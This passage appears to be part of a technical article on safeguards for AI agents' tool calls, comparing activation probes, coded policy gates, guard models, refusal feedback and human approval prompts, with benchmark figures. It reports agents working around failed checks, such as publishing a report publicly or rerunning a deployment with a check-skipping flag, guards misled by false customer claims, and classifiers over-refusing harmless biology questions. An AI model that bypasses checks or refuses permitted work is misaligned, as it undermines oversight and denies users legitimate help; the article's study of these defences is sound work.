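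*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reduces the computation needed by screening all traffic with a linear probe. As the protected model generates each token, it computes thousands of internal values (activations). The probe multiplies each value by a learned weight and adds the results to get a score z. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, this takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for even a small separate classifier.

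One odd token could give a high score in a harmless response, and a single false alarm ends the response. During training, Cunningham and colleagues therefore averaged the score over the last M = 16 tokens:

$$\bar z_t = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=0}^{M-1} z_{t-k}$$

If a positive score indicates harm, and one token scores 8 and the other 15 each score −2, the average is (8 − 30)/16, or about −1.4, and the response continues. Sustained harmful text would raise the average above zero. In practice, the probe keeps a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, which needs less memory.

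When the probe's score passes a threshold, the text goes to a separate classifier. The system then combines the two scores, with weights of 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the classifier, and blocks the response if the total is too high. The probe can therefore flag text readily without causing many refusals of legitimate requests.

The cost of such a cascade is easy to estimate. If the first stage costs $c_1$ per response, the second costs $c_2$, and the first passes on a share f of the traffic, the average cost is

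$$c_1 + f\,c_2.$$

An earlier design used a small classifier as the first stage. It needed a third as much compute as the larger second-stage classifier and passed on about 10% of traffic, so the total was 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 of the compute needed to run the larger classifier on everything. The probe uses almost no compute and passes on 5.5% of traffic, for a total of about 0.055. This is about one eighth of the earlier figure, which matches the reduction that Cunningham and colleagues report. However, a probe needs access to the model's activations, so a company that rents a model through an API can't build one.

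The table compares four designs. Its middle column shows the number of serious failures that paid testers found. A serious failure is an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions.

| Design | Computing cost, relative to the first row | Serious failures per 1,000 test queries | Production queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
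| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The final system clearly uses less compute, but it isn't clear that it protects better than the middle two designs. Testers found one serious failure in about 198,000 queries against the final system. At the previous design's rate they would have found about 1.7, so the difference could easily be chance.

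### What the refusal rates count

The 0.050% refusal rate comes from a month of shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the classifiers scored real traffic without blocking anything. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes it as the refusal rate on harmless queries, an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%. But Cunningham and colleagues define it as the share of all queries that the system would have refused. Some of the refused queries may have been harmful, so the rate of false blocks could be lower than 0.050%, and the classifiers' precision is unknown.

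The 87% figure also compares two different measures. The older one is an increase of 0.38 percentage points across 5,000 conversations, which amounts to 19 conversations, and each conversation can contain many queries. The four rates in the table all come from production queries, and there the final system refused about a third fewer queries than the oldest design and slightly more than the middle two.

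An average over all traffic can also hide a high rate for one group of users. If 1% of queries are about biology and a classifier wrongly refuses one in twenty of them, those refusals add only 0.05% to the overall rate. This became a practical problem when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a more capable model, in June 2026. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched it with almost all biology queries blocked to avoid delaying the release by weeks or months. Yet its classifiers for biology, chemistry, cybersecurity and copying of the model triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*.

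In a small outside test by seconds0, Fable 5's classifier blocked 43 of 120 harmless exam questions (36%), while an older Claude model answered all of them. The classifier blocked every high-school biology question and 73% of those on virology, but none in mathematics or philosophy. In August, Anthropic rewrote the constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail and retrained the classifier, which reduced biology-related blocks by about 85%. Anthropic still blocks a "safety margin" of requests that are very probably harmless. It made a similar choice for cybersecurity in Fable 5.1. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), that model's classifiers have fewer false positives than Fable 5's had at launch but are more likely to trigger than those of Claude Opus 5, a less capable model.

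A wide margin makes sense where one missed answer could contribute to a catastrophe, but it would make little sense for an airline, where a missed false claim about baggage costs one customer some money. The low overall rates wouldn't apply to an airline either. Few people ask a chatbot about weapons, so even an imprecise classifier leaves most traffic alone. But nearly every reply from an airline's agent concerns fares or bookings, so a classifier for false policy claims would have to judge almost all of them. It would also need the customer's records to check whether the amount in a reply is correct, because the wording alone isn't enough.

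Much of the damage from a block depends on what happens next. In Anthropic's own applications, an older model answered the blocked Fable 5 requests, so users still got a reply. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that developers who called the model directly got a refusal unless they had switched on the same fallback. A refusal can end an agent's run partway through a task. With the fallback, a different model continues the task, and the developer needs a log entry to know which model performed each step.

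A filter also protects only the traffic it runs on. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's weapons classifiers did not run on conversations from the platforms where contractors rate its models. A setting meant for internal use had switched off the blocking and the logging, and about 50,000 people had access. The refusal rate on other traffic would have looked normal. An operator could detect such a gap by comparing the number of replies the model produced with the number the filter checked.

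## Constraints that need a model's judgement

The airline's cancellation gate lets every insured booking through because the database doesn't record whether the customer is cancelling for health or weather reasons. That information is in the conversation. A search for the word "sick" would miss a customer who writes that her doctor has told her not to fly, and would wrongly match one who writes that he is sick of waiting for his company to confirm the trip.

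Deletions can be even harder. Suppose a user asks a coding agent to delete the old test logs, and the agent proposes deleting a folder that also contains the only copy of last month's results. An access policy can confine deletions to the project, but whether the request covers this one depends on what the user meant.

Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026), in *POLICYGUARD*, split the airline's policy into 43 requirements. By their labels, code could decide 24 of these, 14 from the call's arguments alone and 10 with a database lookup. The other 19 depend at least partly on the dialogue. They include whether the customer agreed after seeing a full summary, and whether the agent checked the facts before offering compensation.

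Code can sometimes check the dialogue indirectly. According to Kang and colleagues, FORGE's published airline policy searches messages for listed phrases. This search fails when a customer uses different wording. A confirmation button would record the customer's agreement in a form that code can check, but it can't determine whether "my daughter has a fever" is a health reason for cancelling her father's ticket.

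### What a guard model reads and returns

The harness can use a guard model instead of a coded gate to judge a tool call before it runs. The guard typically reads the policy, the dialogue (including earlier tool results), and the proposed call, then returns a verdict, often with a reason.

Kang and colleagues work out what a guard loses by not reading the dialogue. Let A be the proposed call, H everything that came before it, and p(H, A) the probability that the call complies with the policy given both. If a guard sees only A and predicts the probability of compliance, its smallest possible mean squared error is

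$$\mathbb{E}\big[p(H,A)\,(1-p(H,A))\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(p(H,A)\mid A)\big].$$

The first term is the uncertainty that remains even with the full history. The second is the extra error from ignoring the history. Suppose an agent makes the same booking call in 100 runs, 80 times after the customer has confirmed and 20 times before. The history shows whether the customer has confirmed, so the first term is zero. Without the history, a guard does best by predicting a 0.8 probability of confirmation each time, for an error of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. If it must allow or refuse each call without the history, it will be wrong in at least 20 runs.

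When Kang and colleagues removed the customer's and agent's messages from their guard's input, the agent failed all 104 runs of the tasks that required a change to the database. With the messages included, it succeeded in 26% of runs on those tasks.

### PolicyGuard's per-tool checklists

Kang and colleagues' PolicyGuard checks only tool calls that change something. Before deployment, a model sorts the tools into those that read and those that write, then uses the policy to draft a checklist for each tool that writes. A second pass compares the drafts with the policy and corrects them. The checklist for booking a flight includes whether the agent searched for flights, whether it offered insurance and got an answer, and whether the customer agreed after seeing all the details.

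At run time, the guard model receives the call, the dialogue, the checklist and the full policy. It marks each item as met or not met, then either passes the call or blocks it and sends the agent a short message listing what is missing. It is prompted to trust only values from tool results, not the customer's claims. Task 48 requires this because the customer gives a false booking time.

An unmet item doesn't automatically block the call, because the policy determines the final decision and some items won't apply. In a stricter version, Kang and colleagues removed the policy and blocked a call if any item was unmet. The share of calls blocked rose from 44% to 60%, and success on tasks that required a change fell from 44% to 29%.

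They tested PolicyGuard on the 50 airline tasks, using the same model as agent and guard. For comparison they ran ToolGuard, which checks calls with generated Python code and doesn't read the dialogue. The table counts a task as solved only if the agent succeeded in all four runs:

| Agent | No guard | ToolGuard | PolicyGuard | Tasks requiring refusal (24), no guard → PolicyGuard | Tasks requiring a change (26), no guard → PolicyGuard |
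|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 46% | 52% | 58% | 18 → 24 | 5 → 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% | 58% | 78% | 23 → 24 | 13 → 15 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 44% | 60% | 18 → 24 | 6 → 6 |

Across the three agents, PolicyGuard gained a net 15 tasks, 13 of which the agent should refuse. The gain on those 13 is statistically clear. On tasks that required a change, PolicyGuard gained seven and lost five, a difference that could easily be chance. In retail and telecom, it solved only one more task out of 114 each, so the airline result may not carry over to other policies.

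Kang and colleagues also had the agent review its own call, with the same policy and checklist. For GPT 5.4, this raised the share of solved tasks from 46% to 50%, compared with 58% for a separate guard. The guard was also GPT 5.4, so a stronger model doesn't explain the difference. The difference is four tasks, though, and they tested self-review with only one model.

The guard was least reliable on facts that code could have looked up. In one run, it accepted the agent's claim that a $200 gift card would cover a $192 fare difference, and the booking tool then rejected the payment because the balance was too low. In another, it approved a booking on a flight that didn't exist. It also let calls through without a required lookup. On tasks that required a change, GPT 5.4 skipped a required lookup before 29% of its changes with PolicyGuard and 34% without it. A read-before-write gate would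 catch every skipped lookup.

### Training a guard on executed calls

PolicyGuard prompts a general-purpose model. *AgentPolicyForge* instead describes how to train a smaller one, Qwen3-14B, for the job. This takes many labelled examples, and a request written to provoke a violation isn't enough to label one, because the agent may respond with a perfectly acceptable call. The training examples therefore come from calls that an agent actually made:

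1. A model writes a request aimed at breaking or respecting a particular rule, such as a $500 limit on transfers.
2. An agent that hasn't seen the policy proposes a call.
3. The call runs in a sandbox that starts from a fixed database, and the software records the result.
4. A judge model labels the call as compliant or violating. Code written for the rule checks it too, and the researchers drop any case that the code can't decide.
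5. The guard trains on equal numbers of both kinds, including violations it missed and compliant calls it wrongly blocked.

The researchers repeated this for ten rounds. Attack strategies that proved useful in training went into an archive, which the request-writing model drew on in later rounds. The guard had to judge each call using only what would be available before execution: the request, the call, the policy, the tool's description and the visible state.

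It can return "verify" as well as "pass" or "block", but in the main test only "block" stopped a call. The researchers compared it with an agent, Claude Sonnet 5, that had the policy in its own prompt. These are the results on the larger test set, with 535 episodes meant to draw out a violation and 535 legitimate ones:

| Setup | Episodes with an executed violation | Legitimate requests refused |
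|---|---|---|
| Policy in the agent's prompt | 14.8% | 8.8% |
| Untrained guard | 19.6% | 3.6% |
| Trained guard | 8.2% | 7.5% |
| Untrained guard, "verify" also blocks | 3.2% | 14.6% |
| Trained guard, "verify" also blocks | 3.0% | 12.5% |

The trained guard let 44% fewer violations through than the prompted agent and refused slightly fewer legitimate requests. On a second set, from groups of scenarios not used in training, it let 40% fewer through. But the two had different tasks, because the prompted agent could change its plan to fit the policy, while the guard judged fixed calls from an agent that hadn't been given the policy. A developer would normally use both, and this comparison doesn't show how well they work together.

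The last two rows suggest that training mostly made the guard block more readily. When "verify" is also treated as a block, the untrained guard misses only slightly more violations than the trained one, and training reduces wrong refusals by only about two percentage points.

Code could also have decided every rule in this test. The rules concern things such as amounts, dates and protected records, and the researchers kept only test cases on which their coded checker gave a definite verdict. A complete set of coded checks would presumably have missed far fewer than 8% of the violations, and *AgentPolicyForge* accepts that developers can use such checks directly where they exist. The result is useful for rules that nobody has yet turned into code, but it provides little evidence about whether a model can judge a customer's reason for cancelling.

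### What guard models wrongly block

In *StepGuard*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a guard model with only 4 billion parameters and then studied its mistakes. Their training data included sets of runs that were identical up to a certain step. In one run the agent then did something unsafe, and in the others it refused or found a safe alternative. They also added legitimate uses of the same tools so that the guard wouldn't learn to treat the tools themselves as dangerous.

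On AgentDojo, the guard reduced attack success from 25.1% to 1.2% with no loss of useful work. On AgentDyn, a benchmark with more open-ended tasks, it reduced attack success from 21.2% to 9.3%, but success on legitimate tasks fell from 73.3% to 66.7%.

For the error study, the guard judged roughly 4,000 recorded runs and single steps from five benchmarks. It got 575 wrong, of which 268 were missed dangers and 307 were false alarms. Zheng and colleagues sorted the false alarms by hand:

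| Cause of the false alarm | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Benign use of a sensitive tool | 134 | 43.6% |
| Suspicious content that the agent handled safely | 79 | 25.7% |
| Poor work mistaken for a safety risk | 64 | 20.8% |
| Authorised action that was external or broad | 15 | 4.9% |
| Other | 15 | 4.9% |

Benign uses of sensitive tools make up the largest group of false alarms (43.6%), even though the training targeted them and the guard is told in its prompt that such tools are not automatically unsafe. This percentage doesn't show how often the guard wrongly flags a payment or deletion, which also depends on how many legitimate ones the benchmarks contain. Almost every call worth checking from an airline's agent uses a sensitive tool, so this kind of mistake could matter more there than in the benchmarks.

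PolicyGuard's false blocks had a different cause. In task 17, the customer replied that yes, they confirmed the changes and the payment, but the Gemini guard blocked the call because the reply wasn't the single word "yes". The agent passed this task in all four runs without the guard and in one of four with it. In task 24, the guard required the agent to offer insurance again, with its price and benefits, to a customer who had already declined it. Kang and colleagues compared the checklists with the policy and found that 5 of the 48 items were stricter than the policy, including one that turned the description of the insurance into something the agent had to recite.

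Testing a guard only on attacks would miss this kind of damage. *TACT-BENCH* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026) therefore pairs each attack on a shop's agent with at least one similar but legitimate request. In one attack, a customer keeps pressing for a new gift card sent to an outside email address. The legitimate counterpart is a refund to a gift card already on the account. The researchers tested six agents with two defences, a set of coded checks based on ToolGuard and a model-based verifier based on PolicyGuard.

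They combine the two kinds of task in one score, which gives credit for a refused attack in proportion to the agent's success on the matching legitimate tasks. Dividing the score by the refusal rate recovers that success, assuming that both count the same refusals:

| Defence, average over six agents | Attack episodes the agent failed | Attacks refused | Success on the matching legitimate tasks (derived) |
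|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.3% | 58.7% | 93% |
| Coded checks | 30.9% | 66.8% | 95% |
| Model-based verifier | 29.9% | 67.4% | 84% |

The last column covers only the counterparts of attacks that the agent refused, and the agent may have failed some of those tasks for reasons other than a block. Still, the figure is 6 to 14 percentage points lower with the verifier for all six agents, but the verifier prevented only slightly more failures than the coded checks.

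This looks like the opposite of Kang and colleagues' result. In their test with Claude Sonnet 4.6, ToolGuard's code reduced the number of tasks solved from 13 to 5, among tasks that required a change. But the two teams used different versions of the code. Hashemi Rad and colleagues' checks came from the shop's policy and could use the results of earlier tool calls, while Kang and colleagues used generated code for a different policy. The quality of the rules seems to matter at least as much as whether code or a model applies them.

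False alarms also add up over a long run. If a guard wrongly blocks a share f of legitimate calls, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false block in a run of n calls is

$$1 - (1-f)^n.$$

A false-block rate of 7% per call gives a 66% chance of at least one false block over 15 calls. *AgentPolicyForge*'s guard got a similar result on an outside set of recorded runs that averaged about 15 steps, blocking something in 12 of the 18 compliant runs. Eighteen runs is a small sample, but the pattern explains why a guard that looks accurate on single calls can still disrupt long tasks.

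### Repeatability, delay and cost

Guard models are less consistent than gates, and their average accuracy may not show this. When Zheng and colleagues repeated their single-step tests, the standard deviation of StepGuard's accuracy was less than 0.6 points. But they also found that TS-Guard, an earlier model that tends to miss dangers, was less consistent on the unsafe examples it already had trouble with. On these, 8.6% of its verdicts flipped, compared with 0.7% on safe examples.

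An attacker can influence a guard that reads the conversation by writing false claims in it. In tests by Kang and colleagues, when the simulated customer insisted that a supervisor had already approved the request, the number of refusal tasks that GPT 5.4 with PolicyGuard got right in all four runs fell from 24 to 21. This was still better than the 18 it got right without a guard, but a gate that checks the booking record wouldn't be affected by the claim.

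The clearest difference is in delay. Coded checks take between microseconds and a few milliseconds, while PolicyGuard makes the agent wait for a full model response before each change:

| Agent and guard | Mean time per task, no guard | With PolicyGuard | Increase | Median delay per passed check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 32.4 s | 45.3 s | 40% | 7.9 s |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 38.7 s | 57.7 s | 49% | 11.3 s |
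| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.5 s | 112.3 s | 66% | 19.2 s |

*NOMOS* reports an even larger increase of 74% for its own reimplementation of PolicyGuard, which made 347 model calls over 250 airline runs. The paper's own coded gate made no model calls. *NOMOS* was comparing a rival with its own system and used a different setup, so the exact figure matters less than the agreement on its rough size. Both teams found that the guard ran only once or twice per task.

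A smaller model reduces the delay. With GPT 5.4-mini as the guard, the median check took 2.6 seconds, and the average task took barely longer than without a guard. The agent solved 52% of tasks in all four runs with this guard, compared with 58% with the full-size guard and 46% with none. StepGuard takes 0.6 seconds per call. Even when it checked every call on AgentDojo, it accounted for only 7% of the time per task.

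PolicyGuard added only 0.7 to 1.6 cents per run. ToolGuard's check is cheap, but with Sonnet and Gemini, runs with ToolGuard cost more than runs with PolicyGuard, probably because blocked agents couldn't work out what to do next and kept retrying.

### Letting code decide first

For the airline's cancellations, a developer can keep the coded gate and call a model only where the gate runs out of data:

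```
def check_cancellation(call, state, dialogue):
    r = state.reservations[call.reservation_id]
    if has_flown_segment(r):                return REJECT("transfer to a human")
    if meets_other_condition(r, state):     return ALLOW    # any condition except insurance
    if r.insurance != "yes":                return REJECT("not eligible")

    reason = ask_model("Why is the customer cancelling?", dialogue,
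                       options=["health", "weather", "other", "not stated"])
    if reason in ("health", "weather"):     return ALLOW
    if reason == "not stated":              return REJECT("ask for the reason")
    return REJECT("insurance does not cover this reason")
```

The model runs only for insured bookings that meet none of the other conditions. If these make up a fifth of cancellations and a check takes 7.9 seconds, the average delay is about 1.6 seconds per cancellation. The model's task is also much easier than that of PolicyGuard's verifier, because it classifies one statement and never compares dates or balances. This rules out the kind of mistake that led to the gift card's approval. A developer can test the classification on a few hundred past conversations.

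In this arrangement the model can refuse calls that the original gate would have allowed, but it can't approve calls that the gate would have refused. The mixed check therefore lets through no more forbidden cancellations than the gate alone. It may block more legitimate ones, for instance when the model misreads a customer's vague description of an illness. Letting the model overrule the code would help some customers whom a badly written rule wrongly refuses, but a persuasive customer could also talk the model into approving a cancellation that should be refused.

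If the model call times out and the harness fails open, only the airline's original gate applies, which may be acceptable for a cheap ticket. For an expensive one, the harness could send the case to a person. A person may be needed even when the call succeeds, to catch a customer who invents an illness, because the model can check whether the stated reason is covered but not whether it is true.

The same division works for the coding agent's deletions. Code can block deletions outside the project and allow the agent to delete files it created during the run. A model can compare the remaining deletions with the user's request, and the harness can ask the user about any that are unclear. Kang and colleagues suggest combining their guard with deterministic checks and human review, but they tested it only on its own, so it is unknown how much the combination would reduce the false blocks in their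 results.

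## What the agent does after a refusal

When the gate refuses the cancellation in task 48, the reservation is safe, but the customer still needs an answer. The agent only has to explain that the booking doesn't qualify. Other tasks require further action. For example, a customer who is entitled to an exchange but hasn't confirmed it won't get it unless the agent asks for confirmation and calls the tool again.

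An early refusal can also make later steps fail. In DTap's medical setting, LeanGuard blocked agents from registering patients, so most later calls failed because the patient didn't exist. Success on legitimate tasks fell from 45.9% to 0.3%.

### The possible responses

A harness can respond to a violation in at least seven ways:

| Response | In the airline's case | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
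| Bare denial | The agent learns only that the call didn't run | A forbidden call looks the same as a technical fault |
| Denial with the violated rule | The agent also learns that the booking meets no cancellation condition | The agent has to work out what to do instead |
| Hint | The agent also gets a next step, such as explaining the refusal | The hint may be wrong |
| Automatic repair | Code looks for a similar call that the policy permits | No edit makes this cancellation valid |
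| Request for user approval | The customer confirms the action | This customer supplied the false booking time |
| Escalation | An employee reviews the case | The customer waits and the airline pays for the time |
| Ending the run | The harness closes the conversation | Any unfinished work stays unfinished |

Developers often combine these, for instance by giving the agent a reason for the first few refusals and then calling in a person.

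In task 48, the agent might call the cancellation tool and receive only a bare denial, "The call was not executed." It couldn't tell whether the booking was ineligible or the server was down, so it would send the same call again and get the same reply. It might then tell the customer that there is a technical problem and suggest trying again tomorrow, which would leave the customer expecting a cancellation that the policy forbids.

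An informative denial could look like this:

```
Not executed: cancel_reservation
Reason: booked 13 days ago; no cancellation condition applies
Repeating this call will not change the result
Next step: tell the customer that the booking does not qualify
```

The agent now has the information it needs to answer the customer correctly, but it might not use it. Reddy and colleagues' gates also returned reasons, yet on task 39 gpt-4o-mini kept making calls that the gate refused.

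The message should also distinguish refusals from other failures, because they need different reactions. The harness in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) sorts the ways a call can end into 13 classes. After a malformed call, the message states that nothing ran and explains how to resend the call. If the run hits a time or spending limit, the message instructs the model to finish with what it has. If the process crashed before recording a result, the message states that the outcome is unknown and that the model must check it before repeating the call.

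The reason given for a refusal can be too detailed, because the agent may repeat it to the customer. A customer who hears that insurance covers only illness and bad weather knows what to claim next. This matters little for an airline that publishes its terms, but a bank wouldn't want its agent to reveal a fraud rule.

### How much an explanation helps

Sankar and colleagues compared a bare denial with one that named the failed rules and gave a hint. LeanGuard's rules can refer to earlier events, so a hint might be to authenticate the customer first. Each of the five Qwen models attempted 278 tasks once under each condition:

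| Model | Blocked calls, bare → feedback | Recovered actions, bare → feedback | Task success, bare → feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 426 → 383 | 5 → 5 | 41.4% → 45.3% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 271 → 144 | 8 → 13 | 66.9% → 72.7% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 91 → 62 | 9 → 12 | 79.5% → 82.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 88 → 57 | 9 → 8 | 80.9% → 83.1% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 107 → 73 | 3 → 10 | 75.9% → 71.2% |
| All | 983 → 719 | 34 → 48 | 68.9% → 70.9% |

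A recovered action is one that LeanGuard first denied and later allowed, after the agent had met the missing requirement. Agents recovered 5.5% of denied actions after a bare denial and 9.1% after feedback (p = 0.02). They also repeated the same call and were denied again after 30% of bare denials, compared with 22% of denials with feedback.

The effect of feedback on task success is much less certain. The overall rise of 2 points could be due to chance (p = 0.13), and models with more recoveries didn't consistently solve more tasks. The 27B model had the largest increase in recoveries but was the only one whose success fell, while the 9B model recovered one fewer action and solved more tasks. Sankar and colleagues found that in 35 of the 43 tasks that the 27B model solved only with bare denials, the run with feedback contained no denial at all, so feedback can't have caused those 35 losses.

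A rough calculation also suggests that recoveries explain little of the rise. Agents solved about three quarters of the runs in which they recovered an action and about 35% of those with a denial but no recovery. If each of the 14 extra recoveries raised the chance of success by this gap of around 40 percentage points, together they would add five or six solved runs out of 1,390, or 0.4 percentage points. Feedback may help in other ways, such as leading the agent to abandon a hopeless call sooner, but this experiment is too noisy to show it.

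A recovery rate of 9.1% looks poor partly because many refused calls should stay refused. Sankar and colleagues sorted all 1,613 policy denials by what would have fixed them:

| What the agent needed | Denials |
|---|---|
| A tool from its own interface | 534 |
| An earlier step, such as authentication | 298 |
| Different argument values | 252 |
| Nothing, because the action was already done | 191 |
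| The customer's approval | 185 |
| Nothing, because the policy forbids the action | 153 |

In 344 cases, the agent should have dropped the tool call. A telecom agent was refused a tool call to the customer's phone and then asked the customer to change the setting. That was the right thing to do, but it doesn't count as a recovery because the refused call never ran.

When an agent can meet a requirement, refusing a call it needs may delay it by only a turn or two. *NOMOS* found that its confirmation rule would have refused five of the six bookings in recorded airline runs that succeeded without a gate. But when the gate was live, agents planned again after a refusal, and success on single attempts rose from 39.2% to 47.6%. That gain was not statistically significant, but the gains for two to four attempts in a row were.

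A harness can also propose the next call. *MENTOR* (2026) describes a system that returns an exact call the policy would allow, either a missing earlier step or a corrected version of the refused call. Its developers found that agents under other systems most often failed by stalling, or repeating a blocked call without learning how to proceed. In one run, an agent cycled through the same three calls dozens of times and continued after the harness instructed it to finish.

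### Repairing the call in code

LeanGuard's developers also built a search that corrects a refused call without using the model. Suppose an account has a budget of 100 units and has spent 60. The agent proposes spending 70 more, which would bring the total to 130, so the policy refuses. The search tries other amounts and finds that 40 fits exactly.

Let x be the original arguments and C a finite list of candidate edits. The search looks for

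$$\exists x' \in C:\ \text{EditOK}(x, x') \land D(x') = \text{allow},$$

where D is the policy's decision. EditOK is a condition, written by the developer, on which edits keep the user's intent. Without it, the search could "repair" a payment by sending a permitted amount to somebody else. The right condition depends on the task. Cutting 70 to 40 may be fine for an advertising budget, but it would leave a 70-unit invoice partly unpaid.

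The search tries up to 32 candidates in order of preference and returns the first one it can prove the policy allows. It found a repair for 88 of the 252 denials caused by argument values, in a median of 2 milliseconds. Of these repairs, 64 sent a refund to the order's original payment method, and 18 paid for a flight change by card when the agent had tried to use a travel certificate.

Sankar and colleagues ran the search offline, on recorded denials, so no agent received a repair. In 22 of the 88 cases, the agent later made the repaired call by itself, and it solved 16 of those tasks. It solved only 7 of the other 66. The difference is encouraging, but an agent that finds the right call is probably doing better on the task in general. The 88 repairs also cover only about 5% of all denials.

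A repaired call that satisfies the policy may still be wrong for the customer. Someone who asked for a refund to a gift card would probably want to know before the money went to a credit card. It seems safer to give the agent the repaired call as a suggestion than to run it automatically, at least when the repair changes the payer, the amount or the payment method.

### How many times to let the agent try

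Naik, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Guardian Agent Bench*, tested feedback with a fixed limit on retries. Their benchmark, GuardianAgentBench, has 580 scenarios in areas such as email, calendars and customer service. Before each tool call, Claude Sonnet 4.5 ran three checks at once:

- Argument validation looks for missing or unsuitable arguments.
- The tool coverage check looks for a required tool that the agent has skipped.
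- The relevance and cost check looks for redundant or irrelevant calls.

If any check fails, the agent receives the combined feedback and revises its plan. After two failed retries, the harness blocks the call and alerts a person, who gets the full history.

The coverage check is unusual because it targets omissions, which accounted for nearly half of Claude Opus 4.5's failures on the benchmark. But like other checks on tool calls, it runs only when the agent proposes a call.

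Without the guardrails, Opus 4.5 failed 151 scenarios and passed 429. With them, it passed 30 of the 151 (19.9%) and failed 2 of the 429 (0.5%). Ordinary variation between runs should turn passes into failures about as often as failures into passes, so the 30-to-2 split is hard to attribute to chance. Across six models, the guardrails raised the overall score by 2.8 to 7.7 points, while safety instructions in the prompt changed it by −0.3 to +5.5 points.

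The 0.5% is the share of otherwise passing scenarios that the guardrails caused to fail, not the share of good calls they refused, so it excludes mistaken refusals that the agent got past. Sonnet 4.5 also generated the scenarios and judged the runs, so the guardrails may have steered agents towards the sequence of calls that the same model would score as correct. The judge agreed with people on 56 of 60 sampled cases, though.

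An imperfect check causes much less disruption if the agent can continue after a refusal. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a mode of the company's coding agent in which a model approves or blocks actions in place of the user. On 10,000 real tool calls, the model wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. If every block ended the run, about 33% of runs with 100 harmless calls would end needlessly, assuming errors are independent. Auto mode instead gives the agent the reason for the block and tells it to look for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row or 20 in total, the harness hands control to the user, or ends the run if there is no user.

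Whether a constraint blocks a call depends on what happens when the agent runs out of retries. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) sets up two options on τ²-bench. In both, the agent can redraft a refused call twice. If the last draft still fails the check, the first option lets it go ahead, while the second blocks it and ends the episode. The first option is only advisory, because an agent that persists will always get through. It may suit a noisy check on an action that is easy to undo, but not a rule about refunds.

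### Refusals that lead to a detour

An agent that can't retry a call may look for another way to reach the same goal, and that way may have fewer safeguards. *The Detour Is the Danger* (2026) gives the example of an agent that must scan a file before uploading it. If the scanner is down, the agent might use another scanner, or it might upload the file with a different tool and skip the scan, and either would complete the user's task.

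Anthropic has seen agents work around failed steps in its own use. When an upload to an internal drive failed, one agent tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. Another agent met a failed check before a software deployment and tried again with a flag that skips the check. Anthropic's auto mode is designed to block both actions, but it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted.

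An agent can get around a narrow constraint especially easily because the constraint usually covers only one tool. If the airline's gate blocks a refund through the cancellation tool, the agent could offer the same amount as a compensation certificate. The developer can reduce this risk by basing the rule on the effect, here money going to the customer, and applying the rule to every tool that can produce that effect. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, adds that a user who denies a request may object to the aim, not just the method. In that case, an agent that finds another method complies with the permission but still does what the user didn't want.

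### Asking a person

Approval requests help only if the person reads them, and much of the evidence suggests that people often don't. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those actions are presumably harmless, so the rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless. Anthropic therefore paid 1,053 testers to work on coding tasks and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

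Anthropic was promoting auto mode when it published these figures, and the testers worked in a test environment where a mistake would do them no harm. People protecting their own files might be more careful. Still, developers' own accounts are consistent with these figures. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents, and 64% said they often approve at least one type of action without close review, as did 61% of those who carefully review most or all of the agent's code. Developers who gave their agents more autonomy also tended to look less closely at the approval requests they still received.

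Asking users for approval less often doesn't always help. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated agent through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. People who had to approve every action let through 40.3% of the out-of-task actions. Others first set rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for categories such as spending and deleting. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules and saw about 11 prompts instead of 18, yet they approved 66.8% of the out-of-task actions they were asked about.

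Some of these approvals may have been sensible. Many people would welcome the most popular out-of-task action, a call to the airport to confirm the flight. But over a third of the people who approved every action individually also let the agent read their private messages.

The content of a permission prompt probably matters as much as its frequency. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files. In 80 of them the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt didn't show what the action would do. A request to run `python3 setup.py`, for example, looks routine, but approving it allows whatever is in the script. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes having users approve a whole plan as one way to ask them less often. Anthropic's users reject 39% of plans, compared with 3% of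 individual permission requests. They are evidently reading the plans, though they may reject them for reasons unrelated to safety.

For a disputed cancellation, the request to an employee should show the booking date in the record, the customer's claim and the rule that failed. The question "Allow cancellation?" alone would not give the employee enough information to decide.

### When the check itself fails

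When a check crashes, times out or finds that a field is missing, the harness has to fail open or fail closed. Let v be the share of affected calls that the policy forbids, H the harm when a forbidden call runs, and D the cost of refusing a legitimate one. Failing closed is cheaper on average when

$$vH > (1-v)D.$$

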